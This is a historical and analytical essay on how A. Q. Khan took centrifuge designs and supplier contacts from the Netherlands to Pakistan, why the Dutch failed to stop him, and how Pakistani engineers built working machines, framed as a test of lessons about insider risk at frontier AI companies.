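# The A. Q. Khan network: how one insider's knowledge fed covert nuclear programs, and what that suggests about AI

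## The claim about one insider and the background needed to test it

On 15 December 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, left his job in the Netherlands and went home. He took copied blueprints for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) dates the events that followed. By the end of July 1976 Khan had his own enrichment laboratory, which first enriched uranium in April 1978. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. Around then Khan reportedly began ordering more parts than Pakistan needed, and over the next two decades he and a circle of suppliers and middlemen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and, by most accounts, North Korea. The trade collapsed in late 2003, after a ship carrying centrifuge parts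 to Libya was intercepted and Libya decided to give up its weapons program. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed in English on Pakistani television. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards but kept him under house arrest.

The usual lesson from this story is that one insider, meaning a person whose job gives legitimate access to secret knowledge, equipment or contacts, can seed covert programs in several countries. In his master's thesis, Christopher Clary called the network "the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever" (summarised in FAS's *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*). George Tenet, a former CIA director, reportedly described Khan as "at least as dangerous as Osama bin Laden" (Albright and Hinderstein 2005). If the lesson is sound, it should worry anyone responsible for frontier AI, the most capable current AI systems, because an insider at an AI company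 might leave with model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), code or expertise.

Khan's Dutch employer, the engineering firm FDO, was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in URENCO, a uranium enrichment consortium of Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. In Pakistan he first joined the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC), the state body that later developed the country's first generation of nuclear weapons. He quarrelled with its leadership, and Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gave him a separate laboratory, with its plant at Kahuta. The laboratory was renamed Khan Research Laboratories (KRL) in 1981 and remained PAEC's rival. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programs to check that nobody is diverting them to weapons. According to Wood, Glaser and Kemp's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008), its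 inspectors try to detect a diversion early enough for governments to step in, but do not prevent one themselves.

### How a centrifuge plant works, and why it is easy to hide

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant has to sort them by weight, and the difference is only three parts in 238.

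A gas centrifuge separates heavier uranium molecules from lighter ones in a fast-spinning cylinder. Operators feed in uranium hexafluoride gas, and the spin throws it outward, with the heavier molecules collecting a little closer to the wall. This effect is very small, but the gas also circulates, with one stream moving up and another down. The streams trade molecules along their length, so the difference builds up from one end of the cylinder to the other. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares this in a lecture to distilling alcohol in a column, where each level is a bit stronger than the one before. One pipe draws off the slightly enriched gas, and another draws off the depleted remainder.

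A single centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly and holds only a few grams of it at a time, whereas a bomb takes kilograms of metal. Engineers therefore connect centrifuges into cascades, in series so that each stage enriches the gas further, and in parallel so that enough gas gets through. Output per machine rises steeply with the speed of the cylinder and also with its length, so a program with short, slow early models needs more of them. In 2000 Libya ordered parts for 10,000 machines. Laufer points out that, with about 100 parts in each, this comes to roughly a million components. A program that has the drawings still has to make or buy all those components.

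The older method, gaseous diffusion, pushes the gas through membranes with very fine pores, which the lighter molecules hit slightly more often. Each stage enriches so little that a plant for weapon material needs about 1,000 stages in a row, compared with 100 or fewer for a centrifuge plant. Kemp's example is K-25, the American diffusion plant built at the end of the Manhattan Project (the wartime effort to make the first atomic bombs). It covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people and used three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. He estimates that about 2,500 centrifuges could match its output in a building the size of a high school gymnasium, using about as much electricity as an office block. Wood and colleagues put a centrifuge plant's power use at about 160 watts per square metre, roughly the same as a food services business, and a diffusion plant's at 10,000.

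So a centrifuge plant gives off little heat for a satellite to detect and doesn't need an unusual building. Very little gas escapes either, because most of the pipework runs below atmospheric pressure and a leak lets air in. Wood and colleagues conclude that finding a covert plant is impractical unless one already knows where to look. Owning centrifuges also proves nothing legally about intent, because the same machines make reactor fuel and bomb material, and a plant sized for one commercial reactor could produce enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. All of this concerns the plant itself, and is much weaker evidence about whether a government can hide the people, orders and shipments needed to set it up.

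### Written knowledge and practised skill

To understand what Khan carried that Pakistan could use, it helps to distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge, a distinction that Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, takes from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, such as drawings, specifications or computer code, and so can be stored and copied. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps cannot be, so it passes mainly through practice or from one person to another. For example, someone learning to drive can read a correct and complete description of how to use a clutch and still stall the car.

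The chemist Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell", which Dennis quotes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Dennis's best example is the second US weapons laboratory, which the government opened at Livermore in 1952. Its designers had all the explicit knowledge of the first laboratory, Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. They were also trying novel designs, so a lack of tacit knowledge may not be the only reason for the failures. Carrigan describes Iranian engineers who had plenty of information and materials but kept losing centrifuges, and who eventually traced the trouble to a small habit of the technicians who assembled the machines. She estimates that they lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks to the problem.

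A few weeks is not much, which fits Dennis's overall judgement that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a program fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but probably doesn't stop it. He adds that how much a recipient must learn by practice changes over time. Copying DNA in the laboratory once depended on the one technician per laboratory who could make the reaction work, but later a purchased machine could do it.

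An insider had carried centrifuge technology across borders before Khan encountered it. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union and helped make them mechanically reliable. After his release in 1956 he repeated the work at the University of Virginia, and Wood and colleagues trace a new generation of machines in the United States and the URENCO countries to that work. A report Zippe wrote in 1960 later helped Iraqi scientists, according to Carrigan. But even with the report, Iraq's covert centrifuge program, begun in 1987, floundered until several disaffected German engineers joined and helped it get a working machine.

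Khan brought some of each kind. He also brought supplier contacts, which don't fit neatly into either kind. A list of company names is as easy to copy as a drawing, but knowing whom to call and what they will agree to sell is closer to a skill.

### Six premises

Spelled out, the claim about one insider needs all of the following.

- (A) One person with legitimate access can carry away what a program lacks. That might be drawings, skill, contacts or some mixture, and it has to be the thing that was actually missing.
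- (B) A state can turn it into a working program. This depends on absorption capacity, the recipient's ability to use acquired technology, given its engineers, industry and organization.
- (C) It can be passed on to others who can use it. Selling a centrifuge to a government is much easier than leaving that government able to enrich uranium.
- (D) It brings the result sooner than the recipients' own work would.
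- (E) Others do not find out in time to stop it.
- (F) Frontier AI resembles centrifuges in these respects.

Of these, (D) is the easiest to take for granted. If Pakistan's engineers could have worked out a centrifuge from published research and reached the same point a year or two later, the history of Pakistan's bomb would look much the same without Khan, even though he did steal the designs and the plant at Kahuta did run on machines derived from his drawings. Some scholars think this is close to the truth. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. If he is right, much of what people attribute to Khan would have happened anyway.

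(C) and (E) are also in tension. A state that buys from a network depends on middlemen, freight companies and other customers, any of whom may talk or come under surveillance, while a state that builds everything at home gives outsiders little to notice. The help that makes a weak program possible may therefore also expose it, so judging the whole claim requires weighing the time a recipient gained against the added risk of being discovered.

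The answer to (F) may differ from premise to premise. Unlike a centrifuge drawing, model weights are a finished product, which makes (A) and (B) look easier to satisfy for AI. But whoever takes the weights also needs compute, meaning the chips and electric power to run them.

### How good the evidence is

Khan knew more than anyone else about the network, and his story changed with his circumstances. On 10 December 2003, with KRL managers already under arrest, he wrote a letter to his wife for safekeeping. Playboy's *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (2012) recounts that the letter named Iran, Libya and North Korea and held Pakistan's generals ultimately responsible. Eight weeks later, in the statement reproduced in *AQ Khan's Televised Appology* (2004), he took full responsibility and denied that the government had ever authorised anything. In 2008 he told Palmer, in *Pakistan Scientist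 Recants Nuke Confession*, that he "was not involved in any nuclear proliferation". He also said, as Time reported, that the confession was "not of my own free will". Arms Control Wonk (2011), a specialist blog, noted that by 2011 he had moved from blaming the military to blaming foreign suppliers who, he said, had acted independently of him. He also dismissed a Washington Post article as a "pack of lies", although the Institute for Science and International Security's *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan* notes that it rested largely on his own written statement.

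Khan had something at stake each time. He confessed under house arrest, while his pardon was still undecided, and retracted the confession once Musharraf was losing power. The letter seems more candid, but it includes instructions for getting his version to sympathetic journalists. It probably deserves the most weight where it reflects badly on him, as when he admits that he "must have got money", about $1 million, from the Iranian deal.

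If the generals ordered the sales, Khan was acting as the state's agent, and the case is weaker evidence of what a lone insider can do. Many Pakistanis and independent analysts suspected that the generals were behind the sales the day after the confession, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). Nobody outside Pakistan has had a proper chance to settle the question. In September 2004 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that Pakistan had not let his agency talk to Khan, as Dawn's *IAEA denied access to A.Q. Khan* (2004) reported. That December a foreign ministry spokesman ruled out even indirect questioning, according to Dawn, and in 2010 another called Khan "a closed chapter" in The Express Tribune's *FO rules out foreign access to AQ Khan*. Outsiders seem to have received a report by Pakistani intelligence instead of an interview, and Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents*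 (2011) described its omissions as revealing.

Much of the remaining record comes from unnamed officials. One of them gave the first news of Khan's written confession, telling reporters, including RFE/RL (2004), that the government had authorised nothing. Laufer often uses "reportedly" and "is suspected" in his chronology, and he says at the start that the full extent of Khan's dealings is unknown. One entry describes a 1990 memo in which Khan appears to offer Iraq a bomb design, but investigators never established whether the memo was authentic. The Dutch record also has gaps, and the government's own inquiry, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair* (1979), became public only in December 2005, a quarter of a century after parliament debated an adapted version.

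The physical evidence is much better. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found traces of enriched uranium on Iranian centrifuge equipment. Iran preferred to blame its supplier rather than admit undeclared enrichment, so it produced the original drawings that Khan had supplied. That explanation suited Iran, but the drawings exist whatever its motives. Libya opened its program to inspectors and declared its foreign purchases. The National Security Archive's *New Documents Cite A. Q. Khan’s Lead Role in Pakistani “Shopping Expeditions”* also provides documents from 1978 and 1979 on Pakistan's early buying that don't depend on Khan's word. The evidence is weakest for North Korea, which made no disclosure comparable to Libya's. As of 2005, Laufer could not say when the nuclear transfers began or what they included.

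## What Khan took from the Netherlands and why he was not stopped

Khan's time in Dutch industry supports most of premise (A), that one person with legitimate access can take what a program lacks. But his access was less legitimate than that, and he still needed help from his old workplace after he left.

### How he got access

Khan earned a degree in metallurgical engineering at Delft in the Netherlands in 1967 and a doctorate at Leuven in Belgium in 1972. He joined FDO in May 1972 and worked on strengthening the metal parts of centrifuges. According to Laufer, he visited the enrichment plant in Almelo within a week, on 8 May, to see how the centrifuges ran. He had no official clearance to be there, but his employers let him go then and on many later visits.

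So Khan fits the definition of an insider only with a qualification. His job put him near the secrets, but his bosses chose not to apply formal rules that would have kept him further away. They seem to have thought well of him. A letter of recommendation from FDO is among the attachments to the Dutch government's inquiry, which appear in *WOB*, a collection of released documents from the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel.

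In late 1974 UCN, the Dutch partner in URENCO, asked Khan to translate German documents on two more advanced centrifuge designs, the G-1 and the G-2, into Dutch. Khan, who had studied in West Berlin, had unsupervised access to the documents for 16 days. A metallurgist working on particular components has little reason to read about a whole centrifuge, but the translation presumably gave Khan a reason to.

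### Why he did it

Khan seems to have volunteered, for what look like patriotic reasons, rather than been planted at FDO. He had worked there for two years when India carried out its first nuclear test, on 18 May 1974, and he wrote to Prime Minister Bhutto to offer his services only that September. The translation, which was his best opportunity, came a few months after the letter, when he had apparently already made up his mind.

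One of Laufer's entries fits this less well. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started at FDO, because he kept asking technical questions unrelated to his own projects. If that is right, Khan was collecting information, or at least was unusually curious, well before the Indian test. But Laufer gives no source, and Khan may have asked those questions simply because he was a keen new engineer.

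Pakistan was also buying equipment before Khan left the Netherlands. In August 1975 S. A. Butt, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for high-frequency inverters, which control the motors of centrifuges. Purchases picked up in the following years, and many of the parts came from Dutch companies that Khan knew. Laufer does not say who told Butt what to order. Khan is the obvious candidate, and if it was him, information was leaving the Netherlands at least four months before he did. Arresting him that autumn would have kept him out of Pakistan, which might have mattered a great deal, but it would not have recovered any information he had already passed on.

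### Drawings, suppliers and experience

Khan went home with the blueprints, the supplier list and three and a half years of working experience. The blueprints attract the most attention, but Laufer ranks the supplier list above them. He writes, in passing and without argument, that knowledge of the technology laid the foundation for what followed, and "more importantly, the companies from which to obtain the necessary components". Early press coverage had a similar emphasis. The Washington Post reported in 1979 that Khan had left with "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints for the plant" (quoted in Mian 2007, *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*), hedging only on the blueprints.

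There is good reason to think Laufer is right. A drawing specifies a part but doesn't convey the tacit knowledge needed to make it. A company that has already made the part for URENCO has that knowledge, so a buyer can order the part without learning how to make it. The list therefore partly substituted for skills Pakistan didn't have. But a buyer also has to know what to ask for, so the list would have been worth much less without the drawings, and the two are hard to value separately.

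The contacts also lasted and grew in number. Henk Slebos, a lifelong friend of Khan's who became one of his main Dutch suppliers, claimed to have dealt with "maybe even 1,000" European companies, according to research that Mian cites. Gotthard Lerch worked in the 1970s for Leybold Heraeus, a German maker of vacuum equipment that supplied several secret weapons programs. Albright and Hinderstein report in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that Swiss police arrested Lerch in November 2004 over parts for Libya.

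Khan's own experience is the hardest to assess, because nobody can list everything a person knows. A rough test is how much he still asked for once he was in Pakistan, which was quite a lot. In mid-1977 he wrote to Frits Veerman, a former colleague at FDO, asking him to photograph things that were state secrets. The Ministerie van BZK's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo by lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry on how the state had treated Veerman, treats the letter as an established fact. It also reports FDO's former lawyer's recollection that prosecutors investigated the company for sending parts to Pakistan at Khan's request while he was supposedly on holiday there.

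Veerman went further at a ministry hearing in October 2020, the record of which is appended to the Ministerie van BZK's *Beslissing op klacht*. He said that directors of FDO and its parent company, Stork, had travelled to Pakistan to discuss Khan's orders, and that Pakistani technicians had come to Stork for training. His word is the only evidence for the training. To support his claim about the trips, he read out an email in which, he said, Stork admitted that some of its staff had gone on a junket to Pakistan and that the company had told the economics ministry a false story. The government inquiry's attachments also include a summary of FDO's deals with Pakistan, so some trade certainly took place.

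Premise (A) therefore needs qualifying. Khan did not take everything he needed, though he took enough to start a program and knew whom to ask for the rest. For more than a year after he left, part of what Pakistan lacked was still in the Netherlands, where the Dutch could in principle have withheld it.

### Which designs became the P-1 and P-2

Accounts differ on which URENCO machines Pakistan copied. Laufer traces both of Pakistan's early models to the German documents that Khan translated, the P-1 to the G-1 and the P-2 to the G-2. But in January 2005 the Dutch radio program Argos reported that Khan had taken much more advanced Dutch technology than anyone had admitted, and that the centrifuges found in Iran and Libya derived from it. The archive site Kernenergie in Nederland (2005) reproduces the report. Until then, the usual assumption was that he had stolen outdated designs.

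Argos had some evidence. An official report of July 1979 said that Khan had obtained parts of a very advanced Dutch centrifuge technology known as 4M, as Kernenergie in Nederland also records. The version the government gave parliament did not mention the 4M and was vague about what else he might have taken.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the 1979 report describes what Khan obtained and Laufer's statement describes what Pakistan built. Khan could easily have obtained both Dutch and German designs. The G-2 is the most likely source for the P-2, since Laufer's derivation fits Khan's translation job and the Argos claim is too general to outweigh it. The P-1 seems more likely to have a Dutch origin, or at least a large Dutch contribution, than a purely German one. Khan spent over three years at a subcontractor to the Dutch partner but had the German papers unsupervised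 for 16 days. The officials who named the 4M were also investigating the loss at the time, whereas Laufer summarised it a quarter of a century later without giving his source. This evidence does not settle the P-1's origin.

Where the P-1 design came from affects what kind of security failure this was. If both machines came from the German documents, then one careless assignment caused most of the damage, and a supervisor in the room might have prevented it. If the P-1 came from Dutch work, Khan could have learned the design through his ordinary work, and preventing that would have meant not employing him there or limiting his access to the components he worked on.

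### The colleague who reported him

Frits Veerman had studied precision engineering and worked in FDO's technical laboratory, where he became the company's photographer. He and Khan were friendly, and by his own account he took Khan everywhere with him until he realised something was wrong. In mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. In a later conversation there, people let him understand that they were interested in the centrifuge project and expected him to supply information. More than once somebody offered him a free ticket to Pakistan. Veerman described all this in September 1976, and the government's working group included it in its report of October 1979, which the Ministerie van BZK memo summarises. The report dates the conversation at Khan's home to mid-1976, when Khan was already working in Pakistan. Either the date is wrong or Khan was back on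 a visit. A visit is possible, because Veerman said that Khan flew to Brussels about three months after leaving, hired a car and drove round the Netherlands doing business.

According to the interior ministry's chronology, Veerman's warnings in 1975 and 1976 were either anonymous or general, which complicates the popular account that he raised the alarm in time and his superiors ignored him. The Socialist member Krista van Velzen gave a version of that account in a January 2006 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, when she said that much misery could have been avoided if someone had listened. In 1975 Veerman telephoned the parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. The ministry's lawyers could not establish whether he named Khan. When nothing happened, he called again, still anonymously. In 1976, during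 a car journey, he told his manager he was surprised that a foreign colleague came across information that he himself had needed a security check to see. He kept the remark general because he knew that the manager and Khan got on well.

Veerman made his first specific accusation in September 1976, nine months after Khan had left. He made it to the parent company's management, with an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service, present. Veerman later told the police that he had informed his superiors while Khan still worked at FDO, but both the working group and the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority concluded that he first did so in September 1976. At the 2020 hearing, Veerman himself said that he had not dared to speak earlier. Some of the managers had studied with Khan, and Veerman expected them to protect him.

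So listening to Veerman probably would not have kept Khan in the Netherlands. Two anonymous calls to a secretary, which may not have named Khan, were not much to act on. Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about the case, also finds it debatable whether the Dutch could have stopped Khan by taking Veerman seriously, and thinks better intelligence work by the BVD might have done it. But a prompt response in September 1976 could have cut off the letters, visits and shipments that followed. At that point Pakistan had had a separate enrichment laboratory for less than two months and had not yet enriched any uranium.

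In the summer of 1977 Veerman showed FDO's management the letter in which Khan asked for photographs. According to a 1979 BVD report, someone at FDO asked him several times to hand it over, saying that it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got hold of it and that it would be better to burn it. Veerman refused. On 7 October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, on the grounds that technical progress and a weak economy had left too little work. He lost his job on 1 July 1978. When BVD officers visited him a year later, he gave them his original letters from Khan and a tape that was supposed to contain their last telephone call. The tape was the wrong one, and he later exchanged it.

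Veerman's later accounts of his treatment should be read with some caution. He estimated that the BVD and the police had questioned him about thirty times. BVD files show three conversations, one in 1976 and two in 1979, and the number in a 1980 police record is three or four. He described his interview as a witness in February 1983 as a day behind locked doors with ten or twelve men, who told him that he had lost his job for talking about Khan and should now keep quiet. No record of the interview survives, and the Ministerie van BZK concluded that it could not judge what had happened. Van Delft, otherwise sympathetic, found that Veerman's versions of crucial events sometimes differed, and Veerman's son said that his father could exaggerate. In one version Veerman left the building in triumph with a generous expenses payment, and in another a dozen men had bullied him for two days.

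His central complaint has held up better. On 7 July 2020 the Whistleblowers Authority found it plausible that reporting his suspicions had caused FDO to change his duties and then dismiss him, according to the interior minister's summary in her answers to parliament (Van Raak and Ollongren (2020), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). It recognised him as a whistleblower, more than forty years later. The National Ombudsman had ruled in 1986 that the dismissal was not directly connected to what Veerman had told the BVD. The two findings seem to conflict, but they may both be right, because the Ombudsman was examining the conduct of the state and the Authority could examine only the employer. FDO may have punished him for speaking up, but nobody has shown that the government was involved.

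Veerman died in February 2021, while the ministry was still investigating his complaints against the state. In January 2022 the minister told parliament that he had done his civic duty and that she deeply regretted how long he had waited for recognition. She also said she had found no harm done by the government and saw no reason to pay compensation (Ministerie van BZK, *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie*, 2022). She conceded in her letter that much could no longer be investigated after more than forty years.

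### Did the CIA protect him?

Whatever effect Veerman's calls had, the Dutch had some suspicion of Khan before he left. Laufer reports that Khan asked "suspicious questions" at a nuclear trade show in Switzerland, and that in October 1975, as the authorities grew more concerned, he had to move away from enrichment work. The authorities did not arrest him, and he left the country two months later.

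A popular explanation for why the Dutch did not arrest Khan is that the Americans asked them not to. Laufer states as fact, without naming a source, that US intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, so that they could keep watching him. Others put the first occasion in 1975. Leonard Weiss, reviewing David Albright's *Peddling Peril* (2010), notes that it contradicts another book, *The Nuclear Jihadist*, on whether the CIA advised the BVD against an arrest that year. Weiss leaves readers to decide whose source to believe. That is hard to do, since *Peddling Peril* alone refers to unidentified sources 95 times by his count.

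The most senior person to make the claim is Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister. Exactly what he claimed is unclear even from the 2006 Tweede Kamer debate that it helped to provoke, in which three members gave quite different accounts of it. Van Velzen said that, by Lubbers's account, American intelligence had interfered very heavily. Van Baalen understood Lubbers to think that the CIA might have been involved and had in effect tipped Khan off in order to follow him. Blom had read in the press that Lubbers heard nothing from the CIA and therefore assumed that he need not have Khan prosecuted, which would mean there was no American request.

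The justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, denied it, saying that his study of the files showed no American influence. Some months later he told parliament that the criminal file on Khan had disappeared, and Van Velzen asked which files he had been studying. His denial is therefore weak evidence too. It shows that the surviving papers contain no trace of a request, but a request between intelligence services might never have reached a justice ministry file.

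It seems possible that the Americans asked the Dutch to hold off at least once. Weiss also describes the CIA collecting a good deal of information on the network during the 1970s and 1980s without any arrests following, which is consistent with such a request. The more specific claim that the Americans intervened twice appears to have no support beyond repetition, and it isn't needed to explain what happened. In 1975 the Dutch had suspicions but apparently little proof, and a respected engineering company had reasons to avoid a scandal. Moving Khan to other work must have looked like a sensible precaution, but it only removed his access to new material and left him free to go home with what he already had.

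Whether the Americans intervened in 1975 still matters for premise (E), that others do not find out in time. If they did, two governments knew enough about Khan to consider arresting him and chose to wait, so the failure was one of judgement rather than detection. If they didn't, the Dutch had noticed him but underestimated him. Either way, he was noticed, although he drew suspicion in 1975 for asking too many questions, and nobody could yet have known that he would go on to head Pakistan's enrichment program.

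### The inquiry and the trial

The Dutch government did not work out what it had lost until 1979, when Khan's role in Pakistan was becoming public and URENCO's other partners were pressing for answers. Britain raised the affair with the Dutch that year, and in June the partners' joint committee agreed to review security procedures, as the home secretary told parliament in December (Hansard, 1979). Margaret Thatcher raised it with the Dutch prime minister, Dries van Agt, on 6 December, and he assured her that everything possible was being done to prevent a repetition, according to her written answer (Hansard, 1979).

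By then the government's Bos working group had finished its report. When members of parliament finally got the full text, with only the names removed, they disagreed about how much they had learned from it. Farah Karimi of the Green Left compared it to the script of a very bad spy film, in which everything that could go wrong did. Van Baalen said it had given him no new insights, and that anyone who wanted to know what was really secret should read the newspaper.

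Prosecutors acted even more slowly. In February 1981, more than five years after Khan left, the justice authorities announced a criminal investigation of him and opened preliminary inquiries into FDO and another company, Van Doorne's Transmissie. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, they did not issue an arrest warrant for Khan because they saw no chance of extradition. In November 1983 a court in Amsterdam convicted him in absentia of nuclear espionage and sentenced him to four years in prison.

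In 1985 Khan won an appeal on the ground that he had never received a proper summons. Van Velzen told parliament that the summons had gone to the wrong address. Dutch accounts often call this an acquittal, but the judges ruled on the summons, not on whether Khan was guilty. Prosecutors could have started again but did not. Laufer gives two reasons: Pakistani security made it impossible to serve Khan with a summons, and prosecutors could not obtain the documents he had taken.

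Van Velzen asked for a new prosecution in 2006, but prosecutors would have had very few records to use. In 2005 the state archives inspectorate had concluded that the court had probably destroyed the criminal file under its normal rules, though it could not rule out that someone had borrowed the file and never returned it. When the Dutch Interior Ministry's lawyers searched for it again for Veerman's sake, the regional archive had only the record of the hearing and the judgment of 14 November 1983.

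## Turning stolen drawings into a working plant in Pakistan

Premise (B) is that a state can turn what an insider brings into a working program. Pakistan did, and the dates suggest that scaling up enrichment was harder than starting it. Khan's laboratory, set up on 31 July 1976, took 21 months to enrich its first uranium, in April 1978. It then took roughly four times as long, until the mid-1980s, to produce enough for a weapon. Pakistan tested its first weapons in May 1998. The drawings mainly helped Pakistan get a first machine working, and others there had started on that before Khan came home.

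### The program Khan joined

Pakistani scientists were arguing for a nuclear option by 1967. That summer Munir Ahmad Khan, a Pakistani official at the IAEA (no relation to A. Q. Khan), and the physicist Abdus Salam, who later won the Nobel Prize, urged the government to acquire plutonium technology through its nuclear power program. They thought the nuclear threat from India was imminent and that Pakistan could not "count on someone else's arsenal" (Ahmed 2022, *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb*). President Ayub Khan was unenthusiastic about such proposals. Then Pakistan lost the 1971 war with India, Bhutto came to power, and Munir Khan took over the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC). Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, dates the decision to develop weapons to about 1972, two years before A. Q. Khan wrote to Bhutto.

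PAEC concentrated on plutonium at first, then added uranium enrichment after India's test in May 1974. By Ahmed's account, it had already identified the centrifuge as the most promising method before Khan's letter arrived that September. In February 1975 Bhutto approved a centrifuge laboratory at Chaklala, an air base in Rawalpindi. Khan stayed at FDO for another ten months.

PAEC was also buying abroad by then. Munir Khan saw that supplier countries were tightening their rules because of the Indian test, so in 1975 he gave his staff two years to stockpile everything the project would need. S. A. Butt, the physicist who approached a Dutch company for inverters that August, worked directly under Munir Khan. This weakens the case that A. Q. Khan was already passing on information from the Netherlands, because PAEC was buying for its own centrifuge project. A. Q. Khan may still have told Butt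 what to ask for.

Ahmed's version needs some caution because it comes largely from one side of a feud. He worked from Munir Khan's personal papers and, according to *Pakistan's pathway to the bomb*, a Belfer Center review of the book, also interviewed him. Munir Khan ran PAEC until 1991, lost the centrifuge project to A. Q. Khan and remained his rival for years, so he had good reason to remember the project as going well under PAEC. Ahmed takes the February 1975 approval as proof that Bhutto still had confidence in PAEC. But Bhutto took the project away from PAEC 17 months later, so either his confidence did not last or A. Q. Khan was very persuasive.

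### An independent laboratory

When Khan arrived in Pakistan, he worked inside PAEC's project. In June 1976 he wrote Munir Khan a private, handwritten letter, which Ahmed reprints, about the state of the work. The next month he took over as director of a new organization, Engineering Research Laboratories, which was separate from PAEC, and he could go directly to Bhutto.

Khan began with the prime minister's backing and with help from the army and PAEC. The army's engineers surveyed possible sites, chose Kahuta because it was remote but still close to Rawalpindi, and served as the first building contractor. Army officers then helped run the plant, and the centrifuge team that PAEC had assembled moved there from Chaklala.

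Under Munir Khan, PAEC prized *jugaad*, the habit of solving technical problems by local improvisation, and wanted to make as much as possible at home. A. Q. Khan looked down on this and preferred to buy from abroad. His attitude may well have been right in 1976, although Ahmed counts it against him. Munir Khan himself expected foreign suppliers to become harder to use, which was a good reason to buy quickly and learn to make things later.

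### What the drawings lacked

Ghulam Dastagir Alam, a theoretical physicist with a doctorate from University College London, seems to have been the first person to check Khan's papers closely. He had been working at Chaklala on another way of separating isotopes and had apparently never seen a gas centrifuge. In 1976 PAEC asked him to review the blueprints and components Khan had brought, and he reported that they were incorrect and incomplete.

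That is not surprising, because Khan had worked on particular parts and had seen the German documents on whole machines only briefly. Even a perfect set of drawings would probably have left things out, because URENCO's engineers drew them for people who already knew how to build centrifuges. According to Pakistani accounts of 1976 to 1978, some mechanical parts were incomplete, and the team had not solved the equations that describe how a fast-spinning cylinder behaves.

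Alam worked on the equations with Tasneem Shah, a mathematician with an Oxford doctorate whom he had brought into the project. Other scientists who joined the centrifuge work at Chaklala included Anwar Ali, Javed Arshad Mirza, Fakhr Hashmi and Eqbal Ahmad Khokhar. Together they turned unreliable plans into a working machine. When it first separated uranium, Alam reportedly told his colleagues, "Boys, we have achieved enrichment in Pakistan."

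Some of Alam's admirers go further and credit him with designing and spinning a centrifuge in April 1976, three months before Khan had a laboratory. If that is right, PAEC's project was further along than Khan liked to admit. But it does not show that PAEC could have managed without Khan, who had been in the country with his drawings since December and had discussed the metals with Alam. Spinning a cylinder is also much easier than separating uranium in it. Alam is not a neutral witness either, since he left Khan's laboratory in 1981 after they fell out, by his own account over a proposed sale abroad.

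Ahmed grants that at least some of what Khan brought was useful. He thinks it gave the Pakistanis confidence and a list of the materials and equipment they needed. He means this as a modest assessment, but confidence can help engineers a great deal. When a machine of unknown quality breaks, its builders have to wonder whether the design can work at all. If they know that URENCO runs similar machines every day, they can look for their own mistake instead.

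### The argument that weapons knowledge can be lost

Alam's team had to supply knowledge that the documents did not contain. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that this is true of nuclear weapons generally. Skills, unlike written knowledge, die out unless people practise them and pass them on. They conclude that if every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skills might disappear. Later engineers could still build a bomb, but they would have to reinvent it, even if they had the old documents.

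MacKenzie gives the evidence at greater length in a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Spinardi, drawing partly on the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because the practical engineering was much harder than anyone had expected.

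The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. The designers said that even the best computer programs left out major parts of the physics, and that they considered a prediction fairly good if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. They relied on judgement, which they had learned from tests and from working beside older designers.

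Later programs also took years to copy the American design, even with detailed knowledge of it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave Moscow a detailed description of the design, but the Soviet scientists who tried to copy it still needed four years. When their chief designer, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials questioned why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. Britain had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, yet its copy took five years, longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original.

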